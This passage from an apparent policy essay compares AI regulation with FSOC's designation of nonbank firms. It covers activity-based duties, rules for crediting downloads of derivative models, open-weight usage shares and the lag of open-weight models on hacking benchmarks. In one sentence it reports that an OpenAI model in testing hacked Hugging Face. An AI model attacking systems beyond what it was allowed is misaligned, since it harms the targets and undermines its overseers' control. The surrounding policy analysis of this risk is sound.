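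At its July meeting, FSOC discussed the public comments on the proposed guidance and said it would keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The Treasury's account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), records votes on a budget and on minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 guidance stays in force until FSOC adopts the new version.

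### What activity rules would cover in AI

An activity approach to AI could start with four things that people do with models. The duties in the table are only illustrations.

| Activity | Who might do it | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | A developer, or a hobbyist with a derivative | Test for dangerous abilities first |
| Hosting weights for download | A site such as Hugging Face | Respond to reports of dangerous files |
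| Serving a model to others | A developer or a cloud company | Watch for serious misuse |
| Giving AI agents access to critical systems | A payment company or a hospital network | Limit what the agents can do and keep a way to work without them |

One company could have several of these duties. OpenAI would have one set for publishing gpt-oss-120b and another for serving its hosted models. A cloud company that served gpt-oss-120b to its own customers would also have duties, although it had no part in training the model.

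The main advantage of targeting activities is that it exempts no firm for being small. A laboratory that falls below every threshold in the US state laws would still have to test its model before publishing it, as would a software firm that published a derivative model, even if it had used very little computing power.

Activity rules are also fairer to competitors. Sullivan & Cromwell recount that when FSOC designated individual firms, critics complained that rivals could sell the same products without the extra costs. In AI, ranking firms could also undermine safety. If a ranked developer had to hold back a model that helped people make weapons, but an unranked developer could publish an equally capable one, the rule would achieve very little.

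But such rules can easily cover too much. A student who uploads a small model for sorting spam is publishing weights, and a regulator has no reason to care. The duties would need a threshold, perhaps based on what the model can do or how critical the system is. Regulators who chose a threshold for dangerous abilities would have to test models, which is much of the work that ranking models requires.

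FSOC has had similar trouble deciding which activities are dangerous. Its 2023 framework listed "destabilizing activities" among the weaknesses to look for in the financial system. The 2026 proposal would remove that item because FSOC thinks the earlier framework did not define it clearly and relied on circular reasoning. An AI law would need to name the activities it covers and be updated when people found new ways to spread or use models.

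The four activities also leave out most of the firm-level risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan. None of the duties would make a developer vet its staff or protect its algorithms. A developer that traded on financial markets with an unreleased model would not be publishing, hosting or serving anything, and trading might not count as a critical system.

FSOC's two steps also depend on a regulator already overseeing the activity. Suppose several payment companies let AI agents block or release payments. FSOC could examine how one bad instruction might spread between them, then take the problem to the regulators that supervise payments. If the problem were the publication of dangerous model weights, it would be much less clear which US agency to approach.

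Under the proposal, FSOC could recommend new legislation for financial activities that have no main regulator. It has rarely made such recommendations, and Congress has not acted on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). An activity approach to publishing weights would therefore probably have to begin with a new law and a new regulator.

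### An empty list

Under a rule that puts activities first, regulators may never get to the firms, because someone can always suggest another study or industry-wide rule before FSOC designates a company. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reported that the proposal would make it "all but impossible" for the Federal Reserve to supervise nonbanks. Asset managers and insurers, who would avoid that supervision, welcomed the proposal.

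FSOC's list is already empty. In 2013 and 2014, FSOC designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's finance arm. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and FSOC later dropped its appeal. FSOC itself removed the other three, the last in 2018.

| Guidance | Approach | New designations |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Assess individual firms | 4 |
| 2019 | Activities first | None |
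| 2023 | No priority for activities | None by March 2026 |

The charter of FSOC's committee on designations requires a meeting every quarter. The committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to the *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a council of inspectors general who oversee the financial agencies. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for the committee to consider.

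FSOC has rarely used its formal powers over activities either. The Congressional Research Service found that FSOC had used its formal power to recommend reforms to agencies only once in 15 years. That was in 2012, for money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many investors treat like cash. FSOC also coordinates agencies informally, so this count understates its influence, but the count is not evidence that activity rules replaced the missing designations.

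Still, the activities-first guidance cannot fully explain the empty list. The last company left the list before FSOC adopted that guidance in 2019, although the Treasury had already recommended an activity-based approach in November 2017, according to The National Law Review. FSOC also designated no companies after it dropped the priority for activities in 2023.

Politics probably matters at least as much. FSOC has rewritten its guidance as administrations have changed, and the Treasury Secretary can block any designation. An AI regulator that had to vote on each developer separately could also end up with an empty list, even if the law required it to start with firms.

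### The defenders' answer

Supporters of the proposal do not regard an empty list as a failure. FSOC's member agencies told the inspectors general that FSOC could do its job without meetings of its designations committee. Other committees were watching for risks, so the inspectors general suggested requiring the designations committee to meet only when a company was under in-depth review. But the agencies were judging a body they belong to, and the inspectors general did not conclude whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, because FSOC was about to change it.

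Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, thinks it is extremely difficult to predict how much damage very different nonbanks would do if they failed. In remarks quoted in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, Hill said that designation therefore means "picking winners and losers". Hill also doubts that rules written for large banks would work for many nonbanks.

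Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, wants the regulators who already know the business to deal with risks at their source. Gould, who worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer, thinks FSOC should first ask whether treating a company like a bank would reduce the risk at all. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, goes further and wants Congress to abolish the power to designate nonbanks.

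Hill's doubts apply at least as well to AI. Regulators have watched many financial firms fail, but they have few comparable cases for estimating how much harm a developer's models could do. One set of rules for all large developers might also suit some of them badly, since monitoring customers makes sense for a company that hosts its model but not for one that only publishes weights. Activity rules would give each company duties that match what it does.

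Gould's argument is harder to apply to AI. Sending a problem to the regulators who know the business works when a bank or a hospital uses AI, but there may be no such regulator for publishing model weights. In that case, designating a few large developers might be quicker than waiting for such a regulator.

Regulators can also use activities to decide which firms to list. FSOC has a separate power to designate the systems through which financial firms make payments and settle trades. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight such systems have been on that list continuously since 2012, while the other nonbanks that FSOC designated were all later removed from theirs. International standards go further and presume that every such system is systemically important, at least in its own country.

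An AI law could contain a similar presumption. Any company that let agents control a large share of a country's payments, for example, would be on the list unless it could show that a failure would do little damage. The regulator would not have to vote on each company, and a company could leave the list by giving up the activity.

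## How the ranking changes with the rule for crediting downstream use

Rankings of developers, models and deployers need figures on use, and regulators would have to decide whose figures should include the use of a copied model. When someone downloads a compressed copy, regulators could credit the download to whoever made the copy or to the developer that trained the original. This choice alone can move a company from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

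### Three rules for the same downloads

Suppose people download models 100 times in a month. Lab X's base model accounts for 10 of the downloads and Lab Y's for 30. The other 60 are copies of Lab X's model that R has compressed to run on laptops. R is a repackager, which means it publishes other people's models in more convenient formats.

Regulators could share out the credit in three ways:

- Credit the uploader. Each download counts for whoever published the file. If d(m) is the number of downloads of model m, a maker's score is the sum of d(m) over all the models it published.
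- Look through to the base model. Each download counts for the developer of the base model, however many people have changed the model since. A developer's score is the sum of d(m) over its base models and everything descended from them.
- Split the credit. Each maker keeps a share 1 − λ of the credit that reaches it and passes the share λ to the maker of the parent model. A base developer has nobody to pass credit to, so it keeps all that reaches it. Regulators choose λ, a number between 0 and 1.

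If λ is one half, R keeps 30 of its 60 downloads and passes 30 to Lab X, which already has 10.

| Maker | Credit the uploader | Look through | Split, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Repackager R | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Lab Y | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Splitting is the same as crediting the uploader when λ is 0 and the same as looking through when λ is 1. In between, Lab X has 10 + 60λ and R has 60 − 60λ. Lab X overtakes Lab Y when λ passes one third and overtakes R at about 0.42. R falls behind Lab Y when λ passes one half. Regulators would have to defend a particular value of λ, and the download figures are no help in choosing it.

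Splitting credit is harder to defend when chains are longer. If a model is k steps from its base, the base developer gets λ^k of the credit. Suppose R first publishes a plain copy of Lab X's model and then makes its popular compressed version from that copy. The compressed version is now two steps from the base, so R keeps credit for 45 of its 60 downloads and Lab X gets 15. Lab X's total falls from 40 to 25, which moves it from first place to last, although the models are the same. Regulators could prevent this by treating consecutive steps by one maker as a single step.

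The better rule depends on what might go wrong. If Lab X trained a dangerous flaw into its model, the flaw probably affects all 70 copies, but splitting the credit would give Lab X a score of only 40. If R damaged the safeguards when it compressed the model, the damage affects 60 copies, but looking through would give R a score of zero.

Regulators could instead count each download in full for every maker in the chain. Lab X would then have 70, R 60 and Lab Y 30. The total is 160 because this rule counts some downloads more than once. Bank figures work in a similar way. If one bank lends to another, which lends the money to a company, both report an exposure.

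### Who publishes the files people download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They sometimes credited downloads to the uploader and sometimes to the base model, and they consider both choices valid.

They counted at most one download per user per day, so that a program fetching the same file repeatedly would not inflate the total. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. For most of their rankings, they counted only downloads made within a year of the model's creation.

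The one-year limit excludes old models that software keeps downloading automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its routine tests, although few people use that model for anything else. The limit makes sense for measuring popularity. It would be less suitable for measuring risk, since a hospital may still depend on a model from three years ago, just as a bank remains exposed to a ten-year loan until the borrower repays it.

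The table gives the four accounts with the most downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, crediting the uploader.

| Account | Share of downloads | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Repackages models |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6% | Trains base models |
| comfy | 5.4% | Repackages models |
| Qwen | 4.6% | Trains base models, as part of Alibaba |

Another repackager, mlx-community, had 2.6%. The three repackagers together had 24.4% of downloads, against 14.2% for DeepSeek and Qwen. Longpre and colleagues compare repackagers to cloud providers, because they take models that few people could run and make files that many people can. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of small models, and compression lets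 some people run larger ones.

A regulator that credited downstream use to uploaders would therefore start with a community account that specialises in converting other people's models. Such an account merits attention because one bad conversion could reach many users. But the people who run it did not choose the training data or decide to publish the original weights, and they may know little about either.

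### What looking through changes

The ten most downloaded recent models included repackaged versions, carrying the original models' names, of Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.1 (1.2% of all downloads), Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (1.0%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B (0.9%). Crediting these downloads to the original developers would move 2.1 points to Alibaba and 1.0 to Meta, which was not among the ten largest uploaders. Applying the same rule to all repackaged models could also change the order of the leading labs. DeepSeek was only 5 points ahead of Qwen, so the order depends on whose models lmstudio-community and the other repackagers copied most.

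Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Longpre and colleagues found that by 2025 their share was marginal, even when downloads of derivative models were credited to the base model's developer. Over the same period, developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than 50%.

A short ranking that covered only the 20 largest publishers of open weights would miss about half of recent downloads. Some of those downloads may be of derivatives whose makers never named the original model, in which case downloads are more concentrated than they appear.

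Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, a monopoly scores 1 and a market with many tiny firms scores close to 0. In the invented example, crediting the uploader gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. Looking through gives 0.58 and splitting equally gives 0.34, so the same 100 downloads can look much more concentrated under one rule than under another.

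Looking through the repackager to the original labs can also lower the index. If R's 60 downloads had come equally from Lab X and five other labs, Lab X would have 20 downloads, Lab Y 30 and the other five 10 each. The index would fall from 0.46 to 0.18 because R's downloads would be divided among six labs.

Longpre and colleagues found that concentration among developers was highest before late 2022, when the top 100 had more than 90% of downloads. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own variations, and concentration fell, especially in early 2024. It rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew, and models from Chinese organisations reached 17.1% of recent downloads, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

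A ranking would need updating as the leading developers change. A list of the leading open-weight developers in 2022 would have started with Google, Meta and OpenAI, but none of them was among the ten largest uploaders of new models in 2025.

### Derivatives and missing parents

Qwen is well ahead in more recent figures. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models and found that Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama models. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

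Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by a tag that uploaders can use to name the parent model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only converted to run on their own computers. These exclusions are reasonable for learning which models people build on, but they leave out much of what repackagers do. In the invented example, R's compressed copies would not count as derivatives of Lab X's model.

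In its own count, published in August 2026, Hugging Face found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to Constellation Research. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Many of Unsloth's files are versions of Qwen, so crediting their derivatives to the original model would increase Qwen's lead.

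Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count. The two companies may be counting different platforms or treating derivatives of derivatives differently. A regulator would have to agree on a definition before comparing a company's own count with Hugging Face's.

The family trees behind these counts can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the recorded relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own, and one of those two accounted for most of the later descendants. A few other families went almost 40 generations deep. If regulators split the credit equally at each step, the original developer would get almost no credit for a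 model that far down.

The map includes only relationships that uploaders recorded, and they don't have to name a parent. Missing records shift credit towards the uploader. Suppose R had named Lab X's model as the parent only for derivatives that account for half of its 60 downloads. A regulator trying to look through would give Lab X 40, R 30 and Lab Y 30, the same result as splitting the credit with λ at one half. The regulator might not notice, because a derivative with no named parent looks like an original model.

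Documentation gets worse further down a model's family tree. A parent model's description is on average about twice as long as its child's, and the descriptions of about 30% of derivatives mention automatic generation. Models with no recorded relatives are much more likely to have no description. Some of them are probably derivatives that nobody labelled.

Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families because each has its own weights. This isn't a problem when ranking developers, since both belong to Alibaba. Anyone ranking model families would have to decide whether to combine them, because separate scores could hide how many people use the release as a whole.

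Suppose someone merges Lab X's model with Lab Y's and the result gets 20 downloads. Looking through to the parent models could credit each lab with 10 downloads, or with all 20 because a flaw in either parent might survive the merge. In part of their analysis, Laufer and colleagues used only the first parent listed. That is harmless in a study of how far model families spread, but in a ranking it would let the uploader choose which lab gets the credit by listing its model first.

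Still, regulators would not need to trace two million models. Longpre and colleagues hired people to check the details of 2,875 popular models, including their parent models, and those 2,875 accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A small team could repeat that check every year. The results would be good enough to measure how widely the popular models have spread, but they would leave out a dangerous derivative with 50 downloads.

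### What download counts miss

Download counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used. Hugging Face records a download for any web request to a model's files, as Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* explains. A student who downloads a model and never opens it adds one download, and so does a company that downloads it once, copies it to a thousand servers and answers a million questions a day. Automated tests can add many downloads.

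Download figures also favour small models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. According to theCUBE Research, Qwen had about 55 times as many total downloads as Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the much larger Kimi models. A regulator who ranked the two by downloads would treat Moonshot as a minor developer.

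Heavy use doesn't make a model dangerous either. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face detected explicit images, probably to help websites remove them. A ranking by downloads would have put its maker at or near the top. If that model failed, some websites would show images they meant to block, which is a real harm but not the kind most people worry about with AI.

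These figures do not include private copies. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers have customised. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes.

For comparison, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many companies, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, or 30 trillion a day. So one company's customised models process more text than all the models on OpenRouter, and many of the customised models may have no page on Hugging Face. Lambert calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

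A regulator could ask Fireworks which base models its customers started from. Asking everyone who runs a customised model on their own hardware would be much harder.

### Adding hosted models

Download figures also leave out closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Anthropic would score zero for Claude, however many people used it.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that closed models have about 80% of use, based on daily figures from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open-weight models processed 20.7% of the tokens but brought in 4.2% of the revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models.

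OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the site attracts people who are more willing to use open models, since it is designed to make switching easy. But the data leave out models that people run on their own computers, which must be open-weight or privately built. They also exclude subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, fine-tuned models, and image and video generators. Overall, Nagle and Yue think the figures are more likely to overstate the use of open models than to understate it.

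The 80% estimate is out of date for OpenRouter itself. In a 2026 snapshot, open-weight models processed 69.1% of the tokens that the investor Tunguz could attribute to either open-weight or closed models. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

Vercel, which helps developers build websites and apps, runs a similar service and publishes monthly figures. Open-weight models processed 36% of the service's tokens in July 2026, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

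Surveys and spending data differ widely on how many users open models have. Mozilla found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached production less often. Only 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI through the payments company Ramp in July paid for a platform that serves open models, according to another article in Fortune (2026). That figure would miss a company that ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

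| What the figure measures | Open-weight share |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, May to September 2025 | 20.7% |
| OpenRouter revenue, May to September 2025 | 4.2% |
| OpenRouter tokens, 2026 snapshot | 69.1% |
| Vercel tokens, July 2026 | 36% |
| Vercel spending, July 2026 | 8.6% |
| Vercel tokens, August 2026 | 56% |

Adding a Lab Z to the example shows how hosted use changes a ranking. Lab Z hosts a closed model, publishes nothing, and accounts for all closed use. Open use is divided between Lab X and Lab Y in proportion to their downloads, with downloads of derived models credited to the maker of the base model, so Lab X gets 70% of open use and Lab Y gets 30%.

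| Open-weight share of all use | Lab Z | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 79 | 15 | 6 |
| 56% | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| 69% | 31 | 48 | 21 |

Lab Z leads until the open-weight share reaches about 59%, when Lab X overtakes it. At 69%, each rule for crediting downloads produces a different leader. Crediting the uploader puts R first with 41, looking through puts Lab X first with 48, and splitting equally leaves Lab Z first with 31.

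The real calculation would be harder because the most downloaded open-weight models are not always the most used through hosted services. Qwen led in downloads, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, at 31.1% and 27.2%, according to Lambert and Brand. Their data covered only the ten most used open models each month, which probably understates Qwen's share because its users are spread across many models.

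DeepSeek is the only company in the top four of both Vercel's list for July 2026 and the list of Hugging Face uploaders. On Vercel's list, Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens, DeepSeek about a quarter, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. The download figures are a year older, which explains some of the difference, but Anthropic could not have appeared among the uploaders in any year without publishing a model.

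The order on Vercel also changes quickly. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from almost 40% to 11%. If regulators produced an AI ranking yearly, like the bank list, it could easily be out of date by the time they published it.

Even these hosted figures depend on a crediting rule. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) counts only four labs that serve their own models in its open-weight share: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. If another company serves a Qwen model, those tokens do not count towards the share. But when Vercel measures how many customers use open models, it counts a model no matter who serves it. These two methods closely resemble crediting the uploader and looking through, respectively.

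Regulators would also need to choose whether to measure use by tokens or by spending. Anthropic had 30% of the tokens on Vercel in July but 65% of the spending, while the four open-weight labs had 36% of the tokens and 8.6% of the spending. Spending may better reflect how much customers rely on a model, since they tend to pay for expensive models when mistakes would have serious consequences. But ranking by spending would make a model look less important just because it was cheap, and would leave out models that people run on their own laptops.

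## How much danger lies outside the leading developers

By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the best public closed models, so an ability that starts with a few companies may soon be available to anyone. A ranking of developers would then cover less of the risk than if only the leading developers had models with dangerous abilities. Download and usage figures show how far models have spread, but not how dangerous they are. Records of actual harm are less helpful than estimates of the gap, because developers can log the misuse of hosted models but seldom learn how people misuse downloaded ones.

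### The lag in general ability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a public closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

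The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Measuring the lag at a model's release therefore gives a lower estimate than measuring it on the day of writing.

Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026. Edwards and Emberson work at Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its own index. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates 4.4 months. Its estimate uses data on the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

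Mozilla's method also converts a lag in months into a gap in ability. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as the best open-weight model can. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about seven hours.

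Mozilla found that the figure for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* does not show the gap closing. It lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

### The lag in hacking

General ability matters less to a regulator than particular dangerous abilities, and researchers have measured hacking most closely. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April. They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

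Timing explains part of the difference from Raschka's three months. Lee and Barry published their estimate on 16 October, about seven weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights and before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Counting only up to GLM-5.3's release would have given a lag of about five months. The rest of the difference comes from using different tests and a different model.

Open-weight models can lag closed models by less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026, so its lag was about two months shorter in hacking.

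The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that it lagged more on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

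AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. They also lack the active defenders a real company might have. When a model gets stuck halfway through an attack, the cause could be weak hacking skills or trouble following a long plan.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
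| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A model's rank can change even between two hacking tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding security flaws, slightly more than the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

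The estimated lag may also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* estimates from 17 tests that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may measure ability better. If so, many of the shorter estimates of the lag are too short.

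A regulator that relied on a general index could badly misjudge a particular model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But when UK and US government testers assessed its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

### Models that developers have not released

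All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a developer finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release. The published lag is three months, but for seven months only the developer, or the developer and a few other companies, had the ability.

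Leading developers have models that are not generally available. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July was still in testing, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April. The newest hazards are therefore probably more concentrated among these developers than they appear from public scores. Rules on internal use, like those in the US state laws, may be the only ones that cover these hazards.

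### One ability from April to August

The history of one hacking ability shows how quickly this concentration can end. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it commercially, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws in important software first.

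Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When it published them in late August, Mythos Preview was less than five months old. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks by itself. They compete with Z.ai, but CAISI had also rated the model's hacking ability the highest of any open-weight model.

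A yearly ranking would have been slow to reflect any of this. The bank list published in November 2026 uses figures from the end of 2025, and the table shows what would have happened if an AI ranking had followed the same timetable.

| Date | Event | Who controls access to the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Regulators collect figures for the 2026 ranking | Nobody has it yet |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
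| 14 August 2026 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | A few developers, including Z.ai |
| Late August 2026 | Z.ai publishes the weights | Nobody |
| November 2026 | The 2026 ranking comes out, based on figures from before the ability existed | Nobody |
| November 2027 | The first ranking to take account of Mythos Preview comes out | Nobody |

The first ranking to account for the ability would appear about 15 months after anyone could download a model that had it. Regulators could instead update the ranking every quarter, or whenever a developer's tests revealed a new dangerous ability. Either would be faster, but only the second would be likely to be fast enough if an ability spread within a few weeks.

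GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview can, but not as well. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GLM-5.3 scored 160, so in mid-October, six months after Anthropic's announcement, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. That estimate looks too long if it means the time until a Chinese model could build complete attacks, but reasonable if it means the time until one could do so as well as Mythos Preview.

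By October the leading developers had improved further, and the best closed models scored 171 on the same index. A developer ranking could therefore still correctly identify the companies most likely to reach the next dangerous ability first, even though it would be of little use for identifying who had the previous one.

Suppose the leading developers' models gain a new dangerous ability every three months, and open-weight models follow six months later. After two years there would be eight such abilities, with the latest two exclusive to the leading developers and the other six available to anyone. Most of the danger would lie outside the leading developers if older abilities stay just as dangerous, but with them if danger depends mainly on the newest abilities.

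AISI describes the lag behind the leading developers as time for defenders to prepare. How useful that time is depends on the hazard. It can be very useful against hacking, because a company that has fixed a flaw is no longer vulnerable to attacks that rely on it. Fasano and colleagues report that Mythos Preview helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws. The time is less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body in six months the way a company fixes its software.

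The largest open-weight models are too big for ordinary computers, so most people would have to rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model. This limits access for a while, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models within a year.

A model's price also affects how dangerous it is. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and may do better that way.

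Even so, only a few developers produce the open-weight models that narrow the gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb tracked 324 open-weight models and found that only 23 beat every earlier one. The recent models among those 23 came mainly from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. A ranking based on ability could include all four developers, and regulators could then require tests before each release. A government outside China might have trouble enforcing that requirement.

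### Distillation and the lag

Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

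Similar performance is weak evidence that one developer trained its model on another's answers, because the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes whoever built them. Logs showing that someone systematically collected a hosted model's answers would be much better evidence, but usually only the developer hosting the model has them, and that developer is also the one making the accusation.

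The dates allow for distillation but do not make it the obvious explanation. GPT-5.5 came out in April and GLM-5.2 in June, so Z.ai would have had less than three months to collect GPT-5.5's answers and train on them. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so Z.ai could not simply have signed up to use it. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's hacking ability emerged during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. This does not rule out distillation, because developers can also train on another model's answers at that stage.

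If distillation explains most of the catching up, the leading developers control more of the risk than the lag suggests. They could lengthen the lag by monitoring for customers who seem to be distilling their models, and regulators could require them to do so. If Z.ai and Moonshot would have caught up without distillation, stricter monitoring in the United States would do little to slow them, and a ranking would have to treat them as independent sources of risk.

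### Harm from developers' own systems

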